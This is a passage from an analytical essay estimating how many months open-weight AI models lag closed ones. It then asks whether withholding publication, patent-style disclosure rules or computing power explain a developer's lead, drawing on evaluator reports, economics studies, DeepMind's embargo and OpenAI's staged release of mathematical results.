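CAISI finds the values that best fit the results and converts them to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

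Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this newer open model was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In hacking, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested models on hacking in July. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open models trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The shorter figure comes from 70 separate tasks, and the longer one comes mainly from simulated networks, including one that requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The research group Lyptus found a lag of 5.7 months on its own hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities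 are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

Epoch AI has since estimated that open models trail closed ones by six to seven months in hacking and by about seven months in reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. A 2026 study of 17 benchmarks gave the widest range, with a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose tasks outsiders can't read.

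| Evaluator | Date | What it compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Combined index, average over levels of capability | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | US and Chinese models, daily average since 2023 | 7 (range 4–14) |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields, some private tests | 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Combined index, daily average | 4 (6 under a stricter rule) |
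| Study of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | Dates of reaching set scores | 4–6 public, 8–10 private |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus | 2026 | Hacking tasks | 5.7 |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index, on release days | 3.4 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 overall, 4 in hacking |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | about 7 |
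| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Combined hacking index | 6–7 |

### Why the results differ

Evaluators disagree even about how far behind a single model is. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, was 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, six months behind on CAISI's overall measure and almost seven months behind on AISI's simulated networks. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would put it no more than two months behind.

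Developers can train a model towards tests that everyone can read. GLM-5.2 scored 91% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, the same as Opus 4.8. On a private CAISI test, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, it scored 42% to Opus 4.8's 61%. Similarly, DeepSeek's figures put V4 Pro about two months behind on benchmarks the company chose, while CAISI, which had fixed its list of tests beforehand, found a gap of eight months.

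Training for the test is probably only part of the explanation. Some public benchmarks are too easy to show a gap, such as the school mathematics contests on which GLM-5.2 and its closed rivals all scored at least 95%. OpenAI also had access to part of one private test, a set of hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath, which could have made closed models look better than they were. Still, every evaluator that used private tests found a fairly long lag, so the three- and four-month figures are probably too low for work that no benchmark covers.

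Poor hosting can instead make open models look further behind than they are. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often pay another company to run an open-weight model rather than use the developer's own service, and small errors in that company's setup can lower the score. CAISI avoids most of this problem by downloading the weights, running them on servers it controls and checking that it can reproduce some of the developer's published results. It still found lags of six and eight months. Even then, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on the mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

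Evaluators also test fewer open models than closed ones. If they skip the open model that reached a level first, they record a later one and overstate the lag. Epoch AI warned in October 2025 that it had too few results for two recent open models to score them, so the gap at that time probably looked larger than it was. Closed models also get more chances at a lucky score, which makes them seem to reach each level sooner. The study of 17 benchmarks dropped comparisons where a missing model would probably have changed the result, but left most of those decisions to Claude.

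The choice of skill can affect the measured gap more than any of this. In July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. A week later, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested K3's hacking skills on 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. K3 did not run code of its own choosing through any of them, while the best closed models did so for 20 on average. Results differ even among hacking tests. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat both American models at finding known flaws but trailed both at exploiting them.

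Sources disagree on whether the lag is growing. The study of 17 benchmarks found that it had grown since January 2025, while yaroslavvb found that it had shrunk from almost ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting date, because the lag was long when DeepSeek released V3 that December but short once it released R1, which was much better at reasoning, in January. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts CAISI's widening gap with a roughly constant one on the Artificial Analysis index, and suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. That possibility is a reason to be cautious about CAISI's findings, but its later result for GLM-5.2 was more favorable to the Chinese model.

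A gap in points can shrink while the lag in months stays the same. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference between the two countries' best models at around 3%, the lowest on record. On a test scored out of 100, a model six months behind the leader would trail by 20 points if the leader had risen from 60 to 80 in those six months, but by only three if it had risen from 94 to 97.

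### Models that nobody outside can test

All these estimates depend on models that evaluators can access. Epoch AI notes that closed developers don't always release their most capable models, so its estimate of the lag may be too short. Its table includes a Google DeepMind mathematics system marked "Unreleased", with no score.

In November 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both had unreleased models well ahead of anything the public could use, according to the Ukrainian news site glavnoe.in.ua. Neither company could yet guarantee that these models were safe to release. Axios had spoken to more than 20 people who knew of discussions inside AI companies. An unreleased OpenAI model had also reportedly helped produce hundreds of mathematical proofs. Anonymous insiders may exaggerate what their employers have, but the proofs are some evidence that the models exist and are unusually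 capable. The account doesn't include an estimate of the lead in months.

The size of the effect depends on how long each side waits before releasing a model:

*lag in having the model = lag in release + closed developer's wait − open developer's wait*

Good figures for these waits are rare. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, so it had some version of the model almost four months before releasing it, and possibly longer. SemiAnalysis's figures for GPT-4 and Mythos suggest waits of about four to seven months. Open developers wait too, though perhaps for less time. Moonshot offered K3 to customers on 16 July and planned to release its weights by 27 July, but how long it had used K3 internally is unknown.

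Suppose an open model is released four months after a comparable closed one. If the closed developer held its model for four months before release and the open developer held its own for one, the real lag is seven months. If the closed developer then kept its next model for another six months, open models would seem to be catching up even though the leader's research had continued as before. Some of the researchers in the Axios report want companies to keep their most powerful models internal and sell only limited products based on them. If companies did this, published lags would be a much poorer measure of who leads.

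CAISI's tests come slightly closer to measuring what companies have internally. It tested the leading closed models with their outer safeguards switched off, which avoids refusals and shows more of what the models can do. But the companies still chose which models it could test.

### Open weights are not open research

Most developers of leading open-weight models also keep much of their method secret, so none of these measurements compares open research with secret research. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a profile of GLM-5.2, lists the model's specific training data and methods as undisclosed, although Z.ai lets anyone use the weights, even commercially.

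GLM-5.2 still relies partly on published research. Z.ai adapted a technique from DeepSeek that reduces the computation a model needs to process long texts. The model's lag of a few months is therefore the result of combining other developers' published methods with Z.ai's own secrets. A developer that published its data and full training recipe might be further behind, either because it would be giving away more or because such developers tend to have less money. The usual figures aren't enough to settle this.

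Open models can also fall further behind closed ones when a company changes its release policy, even if no developer's technical knowledge has changed. Meta supplied the best open models for a time, but by April 2026 its newest model, Muse Spark, was available only through its own service.

### What a steady lag says about secrecy

If open models stay about six months behind closed ones, open and closed developers are improving at roughly the same rate, contrary to Aschenbrenner's forecast that the gap would widen. But secrecy is only one of several possible causes of a steady lag.

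Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. The leading American models are closed and the leading Chinese ones are mostly open, so comparing open with closed models also means comparing two countries with different access to chips and money. Within China, closed models don't seem to do better than open ones. In April 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, offered only as a service, scored 149.1 on Epoch AI's index, against 151.6 for Moonshot's open K2.6. The difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, but if closing a model were enough to put a developer ahead, Alibaba should have had a visible advantage.

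The lag disappeared in July 2024, when Meta, an American open developer with plenty of computing power, released Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI rated it on a par with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The lag came back seven weeks later, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview. Secrecy about their training probably helped OpenAI, but DeepSeek responded with R1 within months. We can't separate the causes from one episode, but it suggests that resources can close the gap and that a new secret method can reopen it for a while.

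Being behind may also be why some models are open, as the argument of Mladenovic and colleagues implies. In that case, open models would still trail even if the leaders published everything, as long as any developer that caught up stopped releasing weights.

Distillation could also explain the steady lag. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. A follower that depended on distillation would keep much the same lag however carefully the leader hid its methods, because it couldn't start distilling until the leader released its model. But the steady lag is also consistent with Chinese developers doing most of the work themselves.

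A lead of the same number of months is worth more when progress is faster. A six-month lag is six points on a capability index if the frontier advances by one point a month, and twelve if it advances by two. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months after GPT-5, scored about eight points higher on Epoch AI's index. The best open models trailed by about the same number of points on average in early 2026.

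A change in the lag would be better evidence of what causes it than its average length, but only if a single possible cause changed, which isn't the case now. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind as they face both export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation. If they do, the longer lag alone won't show whether Chinese developers lacked chips or American models' answers to train on.

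## Whether withholding or delaying publication extends a lead

Closed developers might stay some months ahead of open ones even if they published everything, because they have more money and chips. Tracing how rivals could obtain a single method helps show how much secrecy itself adds to the lead.

### How long a method stays exclusive

The model below is a deliberate simplification, made up for this purpose and not taken from any published study. A developer discovers a useful method today. Its rivals could discover the same method themselves after *R* months. Someone could leak it, so that a rival has it working after *K* months. Or the developer could publish it after a delay of *D* months, and rivals could then spend *C* months copying it. The developer has the method to itself until the earliest of these dates, so its exclusive time is

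*E = min(R, K, D + C)*

The letters stand for months here, and *R* and *K* have nothing to do with the numbers of findings in the earlier formula.

Suppose copying a published method takes four months and a leak would give a rival the method after 12 months. A developer that publishes at once has the method to itself for at most four months. Delaying publication by six months raises that limit to ten. The delay gains the developer one month if rivals would have found the method themselves in five months, and six months if they would have needed 18.

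| Months until rivals rediscover the method | Exclusive months, no delay | With a 6-month delay | With a 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 18 | 4 | 10 | 12 |

Doubling the delay to a year helps only in the last row, where the leak cuts the benefit to two months. Secrecy therefore helps most with ideas that rivals are unlikely to have soon, and hardly at all with obvious next steps that several laboratories are already trying.

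A developer can't know *R* when it decides whether to publish. If rivals are equally likely to find the method in any month, and would take ten months on average, a six-month delay raises the expected exclusive time by about three months, from 3.3 to 6.3. Ben Cottier guessed that *R* was six months for GPT-3's main insights, with a range of one to 18. With the copying and leak times above, a six-month delay would have gained OpenAI two months if *R* was six months, nothing if it was one, and the full six months if it was 18.

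If the developer starts selling a model built with the method on the first day, and rivals can work out an equivalent from the product alone in seven months, the developer's exclusive time can't exceed seven months. With *R* at 18, the six-month delay then gains three months. Withholding a paper extends a lead more when customers can't see the method at work, as with a cheaper way to train, than when it produces a new ability that the company advertises.

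Exclusive use of a method does not guarantee a lead in capability, because rivals may have a different method that works just as well, or the method may matter little.

### Publishing patents sooner

Economists have studied a few cases outside AI in which a law, an agreement or a war changed how soon people could use new knowledge. They mostly measured what other people did with the knowledge, rather than the holder's lead. That lead could grow even if everyone, including the holder, progressed more slowly.

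Until late 2000, an inventor who applied for an American patent could keep the application secret until the patent office granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. A new law then required the office to publish applications 18 months after filing. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, studied 316,563 American applications from 1998 to 2003, each with a European "twin" covering the same invention. The European office had followed an 18-month rule since 1977, so the twins show roughly what would have happened without the American change. In the working paper, the researchers reported that the law brought disclosure forward by about two years, but in the 2023 journal version they put it at about a year and a half.

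Later inventors then cited the American patents 14.7% more often over ten years, and the average wait for early citations fell by 25 to 29%. Patents on very similar inventions became less alike, while distantly related ones became more alike. Companies seem to have learned sooner that someone else had already made an invention, and to have switched to related problems.

If a leader keeps its results secret, its rivals may waste money repeating its work, but any rival still working on the same problem might also rediscover the answer. Publishing leads some rivals to move to other problems, but it also gives them a better starting point.

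Hegde and colleagues measured overall progress more than any patent holder's lead. They found that companies whose patents the law made public about 16 months sooner than was typical raised their research spending by 4%. That is evidence against the fear that early disclosure discourages research, but these companies could also read their competitors' patents sooner, so it doesn't show which companies gained an advantage.

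The result on spending applies poorly to AI. A patent holder can stop others from using its invention, and the same law let it claim royalties for use between publication and grant. Applicants who gave up foreign protection could opt out of early publication. An AI developer that explains an unpatented training method has none of these protections. The result on citations should apply better, since engineers can learn from a description whether or not anyone owns the idea.

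*Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* found that the same law benefited patent holders in the biomedical industry, who licensed their patents about ten months sooner on average after the change. Publication lets potential buyers know that an invention exists. This matters less to leading AI companies, which sell access to models and rarely license methods, than to a small laboratory looking for investors or a buyer.

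### Inventions the state kept secret

During the Second World War, the American patent office ordered some applicants to keep their inventions secret. Gross (2022) studied this programme in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*. The office issued more than 11,000 secrecy orders, about one for every 25 patent applications. In fields such as radar and synthetic rubber, it made more than half of applications secret at the height of the war. It lifted nearly all the orders together in November 1945.

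Because secrecy had a common end date, an invention from 1940 could have stayed secret for five years, but one from early 1945 for only a few months. Gross used this difference, comparing both groups with ordinary patents from the same year and field and leaving out the atomic bomb project, whose patents stayed secret. After this adjustment, among companies without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely than those from 1940 to receive any later citations. The difference came mainly from citations in patents filed three or four years afterwards, and then faded. Long secrecy seems to have reduced follow-up invention for a time without permanently suppressing the original ideas.

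Secrecy orders also hurt many of the companies that received them. Companies that received orders for a large share of their patents were less likely to patent in the same field again, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Small companies and those without a government customer were worst affected. Du Pont's catalogues for 1944 and 1946 contained almost none of the new chemical terms that had first appeared in secret patents, which suggests the company couldn't sell those products. Large companies fared better, and Gross thinks some incumbents may even have benefited because competitors couldn't build on new work.

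The orders did keep secrets, as new technical terms from secret patents became noticeably more common in books only after 1945. This is good evidence that a state can impose a long publication delay, but it doesn't show how many months of advantage the United States gained over Germany or Japan. Measuring that would require knowing what German and Japanese engineers would have done with the information.

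A government that classified a laboratory's methods and forbade it to sell the resulting models would closely repeat this policy. A company that chooses secrecy is in a much better position because it can still sell what the secret method produces. Gross's results are therefore more a warning about classified research than about ordinary commercial secrecy.

### Genes, mice and a divided science

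Around 2000, the company Celera raced the public Human Genome Project to sequence human DNA. Celera charged companies for access to its data and restricted what users could do with it, while the public project made its data free. Celera's hold on any gene ended within about two years, once the public project had sequenced the same gene. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams compared genes that Celera sequenced first with genes that the public project sequenced first. She found that Celera's genes had 20 to 30% less subsequent research and product development.

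Williams's result shows that even a short hold can discourage follow-up work on a gene for years. Because she measured everyone's progress, it doesn't show that Celera gained a lasting lead. In the model's terms, *R* was at most two years because a well-funded rival was doing the same work in public, and in 2002 Celera turned from selling data towards developing drugs. The effect on other people's research would probably be smaller in AI, because a developer can often use another training method, while a researcher studying a particular gene can't substitute a different one.

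Access to engineered mice is more like access to a model's weights, because a scientist needs the mouse itself, not just a description. Du Pont controlled the rights to some important kinds and set conditions that many academics disliked. In the late 1990s, the US National Institutes of Health persuaded it to sign agreements giving academics easier terms. *Of Mice and Academics* (2016), by Fiona Murray, Philippe Aghion and colleagues, compared later research using these mice with research using mice the agreements didn't cover. They reported that new researchers entered the field and explored more varied questions, and that scientists did not create fewer new kinds of mice.

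Again, the followers gain. Du Pont could allow this because academics weren't its competitors and companies still needed a commercial licence. An AI company that releases weights also gives them to its rivals, unless it can write and enforce a licence that keeps them out. The study is stronger evidence for giving researchers access to a model than for publishing the method for everyone.

The First World War offers the closest evidence of what happens to rivals who lose access to the best research. The war cut scientists in Germany and its allies off from those in Britain, France and later the United States, and a boycott kept them apart after the fighting ended. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger compared scientists in fields that had relied on leading research from abroad with scientists in fields that had relied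 on leading research from home. Those in fields that had relied on foreign research afterwards published fewer papers in top journals and produced less Nobel-nominated work. Productivity fell twice as much for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%.

This supports part of the case for company secrecy, since it suggests that withholding a few outstanding results can harm rivals more than withholding many ordinary ones. But the size of the effect could be quite different in AI. Both sides lost access to each other's research in 1914, whereas a closed AI company can keep reading other people's papers. Its rivals can also buy its product and hire its staff, which was hardly possible between countries at war.

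### Google DeepMind's embargo

The best-known case of an AI lab deliberately delaying publication is Google DeepMind's, which the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025, citing current and former DeepMind researchers. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, some papers waited up to six months, and managers blocked others entirely, particularly if they contained sensitive information about Google's Gemini models. DeepMind said it still shared a lot of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed. ITdaily traces the change to DeepMind's 2023 merger with Google Brain, Google's other main AI laboratory.

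Withholding some of these papers could not have extended a technical lead. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions that managers also held back papers showing that Google's models performed worse than others and papers describing weaknesses in OpenAI's. Hiding an unflattering comparison may protect sales, but a rival could not have used it to build a better model.

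Google had more to lose from publishing than most developers. In 2022, according to Sifted, DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, and only Meta and the rest of Google had more impact. OpenAI had also built a business on the Transformer, which Google had published. The earlier argument about free-riding implies that rivals are hurt most when a developer that contributes so many of the field's discoveries stops publishing.

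SemiAnalysis found that the leading American laboratories recently released a new model every 51 days. At that rate, a six-month embargo on a paper covers three or four releases, and a rival who then reads the paper may be learning about a method that its owner has already replaced. The embargo could therefore protect a method for most of its useful life, provided that nobody rediscovers or leaks it first.

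Google's results since then don't show whether this worked. Gemini 3 beat its rivals in late 2025, several months after the embargo became public, but by August 2026 Google had fallen behind. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the head of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, who ranked Google's strongest released model behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese developers. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines. DeepMind engineers blamed the company's failure to prioritize coding, which had become the main use for advanced models.

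If the publication rules stayed in force throughout, Google both took and lost the lead under them. This doesn't show that the embargo was useless, because Google might have fallen further behind without it. But whatever Google gained from it was too small to make up for one bad decision about what to build. A proper test would need to establish when Google obtained each result, when it published, and when rivals had an equivalent. Google could supply the first two dates, but its rivals have little reason to supply the third.

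### OpenAI's silence on GPT-4

OpenAI went further with GPT-4 in March 2023. Its technical report gave test scores but, citing competition and safety, no details of GPT-4's size, design, hardware, data or training method. Because OpenAI withheld these details permanently, *D* is unlimited in the model, and exclusive time depends on rediscovery, leaks and what rivals can learn from the product.

GPT-4's design seems to have leaked before Google or Anthropic matched the model's test scores. In July 2023 SemiAnalysis published what it said was the design, including about 1.8 trillion parameters divided among 16 "experts", only a few of which process any given word. OpenAI didn't confirm this. Google announced a model with comparable scores in December, nine months after GPT-4's release, and Anthropic did so the following March. Google had started on its model before the leak, so the leaked details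 can't have been what made it possible.

DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 seven months after OpenAI described GPT-3 in a long paper. Matching GPT-4 took nine months, but it also required far more computing power. The two cases don't show a large benefit from secrecy, though it may have added a few months to OpenAI's lead. OpenAI probably gained more from the roughly seven months between finishing GPT-4 and releasing it, when rivals had no product to study and no proof that such a model was possible.

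### Mathematical results, released in stages

In 2026 OpenAI began withholding and releasing mathematical results from its unreleased models, which were solving problems that people had failed to solve for decades. The company had to decide how much to publish and when. It published a disproof of a well-known geometric conjecture in May and *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August.

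On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar reward. The problem is whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can break down. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that they can, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

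OpenAI's proof shows how a secret can lose its value without anyone publishing it. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI said it started using its best model on the prize problems only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) gives OpenAI's own start date for the effort, 1 September. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives 28 August and reports that about 10,000 copies of the model working together found the proof within 88 hours.

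If OpenAI's account is right, a rumour containing no mathematics reduced *R* to days. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, dispute that account. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. If they are right, the work leaked, and *K* is the relevant time. On either account, keeping the work unpublished didn't keep its owners ahead for long once a rival with enough computing power took an interest.

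A lead from a secret training method should usually last longer than one from a secret proof, because a rival who guesses the method still has to train a model with it. But the proof example suggests that developers who want to keep a discovery secret also have to hide that they have made one.

OpenAI's next announcement looks unwise under the model. In September it said that its internal AI model had solved more than 100 open problems, but didn't say which ones. Other laboratories learned from this that a large-scale attempt was likely to succeed, while nobody outside OpenAI could check the claim. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes mathematicians' complaints about the lack of detail. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, which it had selected after giving the AI model about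 4,000 problems.

OpenAI's October release included summaries of the model's reasoning and estimates of the computing power used, but not the model's name or the prompts. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that OpenAI also left out computing times for individual problems. An independent advisory group of mathematicians, which OpenAI had helped assemble, had recommended more disclosure. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician, advised that claims that a single agent had solved problems from a single prompt be treated as unverified until other people could use the model and reproduce the results.

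Three weeks later, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, OpenAI published its new mathematics, published its computer science while asking outside experts to write explanations, and left the release of its physics to another outside group. The physics result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which is part of the mathematical basis of particle physics and the subject of another Millennium Prize. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and the five physicists who have it want to be convinced it is correct before releasing it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. *Getting Access*, a blog post critical of OpenAI, complained in November that the group was still keeping the proof secret for its own use.

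Most of these theorems would do little to help a rival build a better AI model, so withholding them does little to protect OpenAI's lead. A rival would want the model that found them, or an explanation of how OpenAI trained it, and the company released neither. The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how slow certain computations must be, is a partial exception because it could in theory lead to faster algorithms, but OpenAI published it. Overall, the company has been fairly open with results that advertise its model and very secretive about the method, as one would expect from a company trying to protect a commercial lead.

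### What secrecy costs its holder

The same episode shows how much checking outsiders do without pay. According to Hindustan Times, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof didn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version is probably a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. OpenAI retracted or corrected several papers within days of the October release. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* adds that some reviewers found nonsensical explanations and results others had already published.

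A year earlier, an outsider had corrected a simpler mistake at OpenAI. One of its managers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list, replied at once that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found existing solutions in papers Bloom had missed. If OpenAI had kept the claim internal, its staff might have gone on believing their model could do something it couldn't.

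Losing outside correction probably matters less for training methods than for proofs, because a laboratory can test a new method by training a model with it, and a bad method will usually produce bad scores. The greater loss is that a laboratory that withholds a method has to find all the improvements itself. Other researchers refined DeepSeek's GRPO, for example, and OpenAI says the geometric result it published in May has already inspired further work in mathematics and computer science.

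Secrecy can also slow research inside a company, as it can in a state programme, if managers tell fewer employees about each method. Wartime government research contractors could ask permission to share secret inventions with suppliers they trusted, and Gross found no detectable loss of later citations for the contractors' patents. A company might avoid much of the damage by letting information move freely within a trusted group, although a larger group makes a leak more likely.

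How much a company can let precautions slow its research depends on what it gains from them. If they slow all its research by 10%, as in Aschenbrenner's example, it does 10.8 months' work in a year and loses 1.2. That is more than the one month of exclusive use that a six-month delay gains when *R* is five months, and that gain applies to only one method. If several important methods would each have taken rivals 18 months to find, the same precautions could easily be worthwhile.

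Publication rules may also drive away the people who know the secrets. One anonymous researcher quoted by ITdaily called a ban on publishing "a career killer". Suppose a company puts a six-month embargo on a method that rivals would need 18 months to rediscover. If a frustrated researcher leaves and a competitor therefore has the method working after five months, the embargo gains one month instead of six. The company would have done better to publish on time and keep the researcher.

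Withholding publication has another drawback if outsiders respond by keeping secrets of their own. Buckmaster said that some young mathematicians now fear their use of AI tools contributed to OpenAI's results, and that they may talk less openly about their research. *Getting Access* reports that a recent workshop for theoretical physicists held some sessions for academics only, because participants thought people connected to AI companies would use better models to exploit their ideas. The post relies partly on hearsay, but the worry is understandable.

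Such reactions weaken the strongest argument for closing, which is that a closed company can still read everyone else's research. In the earlier example of eleven equal developers, the closed one would lose 40 of its 90 usable findings if half of the other ten also stopped publishing. AI companies depend much less on unpublished mathematics than on work by other AI researchers, so the reaction so far may do them little harm. The harm would be far greater if AI researchers at universities and rival companies did the same.

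## How much of a lead is secret method and how much is computing power

Keeping a method secret can extend a lead only if methods affect who leads. Many people in the field think chips matter much more, because rivals can copy a method from a paper but cannot copy a data centre.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) connects this view with "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton observed that researchers kept trying to build their own knowledge into AI systems, but breakthroughs more often came from simple methods that could use more computing power. Researchers have since found scaling laws, under which models improve predictably with more training computation. A developer with enough money can therefore get a better model without discovering anything. A chip, unlike an idea, can't serve two companies at once, so,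 as Bostrom expected, computing power would still set developers apart if everyone published.

### The tenfold gap

According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. These totals include the computing used to serve customers. Alibaba, which runs its own cloud business, presumably has much more computing power than either MiniMax or Z.ai.

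Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure the effects of both secret methods and computing power. They took 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and predicted each one's score on a broad test of knowledge from its training computation, release period and developer. If a company's models consistently scored higher than their computation and date would predict, they credited the difference to its "secret sauce". Computation explained 80 to 90% of the performance of the best models. The top model of the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, used about 5,000 times as much computation as the top model of the first, Meta's Llama 2 70B. Over the same time, improvements shared by the whole field were equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in computation.

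But that comparison is between the frontier at two dates, and rivals at any one date are much closer in computing power. A method that needs a tenth of the computation would cancel a competitor's tenfold advantage, even though its effect is small compared with a 5,000-fold increase. Mertens and colleagues also found that the most efficient developers got as much from their computation as small developers would from about 61 times more. Even models from the same company could differ in efficiency by a factor of 41.

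The most efficient companies in the study were Nvidia and Microsoft, neither of which leads at the frontier. The coefficients imply factors of about 10 for OpenAI and 9 for Anthropic, but these are too uncertain to distinguish either company reliably from the small developers. The measurement is weakest for the companies whose secrets matter most, because the study relied on outsiders' estimates of how much computation the large closed models had used and left out reasoning models.

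### Ways round the gap

Epoch AI considers three ways for a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power to keep up. The developer could find better methods faster than the leaders do, copy their methods, or train on their models' answers. Each closes the gap only if it helps the follower more than it helps the leaders.

A shortage of chips may encourage innovation, since engineers have to look for ways to use less computing power and can take risks on a small training run. But the leaders can run more experiments, and they probably have the best researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Epoch AI thinks the richer labs are, if anything, more likely to find new methods, and points out that scaling laws and reasoning models came from OpenAI.

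A leader can also copy an open rival by reading its papers. Even a follower that understood a new model perfectly on its release day would need perhaps three months to train its own. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that copying doesn't replace most of their research.

Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. DeepSeek, with far less computing power, released R1 after 4.3 months. The two times aren't quite comparable, because R1 was a finished model, which is much more than a working experiment. If the rumour is true, though, it is striking evidence for the importance of chips, and it suggests that keeping the method secret did little to hold back a rival with similar resources.

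Epoch AI considers distillation the most promising of the three. It guesses that distillation could cut the computation a follower needs by several times across a broad range of skills, and by much more on a narrow one. The evidence is thin. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on a sixth as much text as the best open models of its size and got better scores, but distillation was only one part of the training method. Epoch AI doubts that the saving reaches a factor of ten.

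It concludes that computing power is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. Better efficiency probably can't make up for having a tenth of a competitor's computing power, it argues, though it might if someone finds another breakthrough as large as reasoning models. It estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the training computation of o1, but the figure for o1 is largely a guess.

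### How fast methods improve

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as the factor by which the computation needed for a given capability falls each year. If a result that took 100 units of computation last year takes 25 today, methods have improved fourfold. One way to estimate the rate is to pick a test score, list each model that reached it with less computation than any earlier model, and see how quickly the amount falls. The other is to fit an equation that links computation, capability and time.

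Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used an equation. They started from a scaling law for a model's error in predicting text:

*L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training text, *E* is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. They then assumed that better methods make each parameter and each word of text more useful every year, as if *N* and *D* had grown. Using 231 models from 2012 to 2023, they found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (with a range of 5 to 14 months), which is close to a threefold improvement a year. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

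Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many benchmarks into one capability score *C* and related it to training computation *F*:

*C = k ln F + b*

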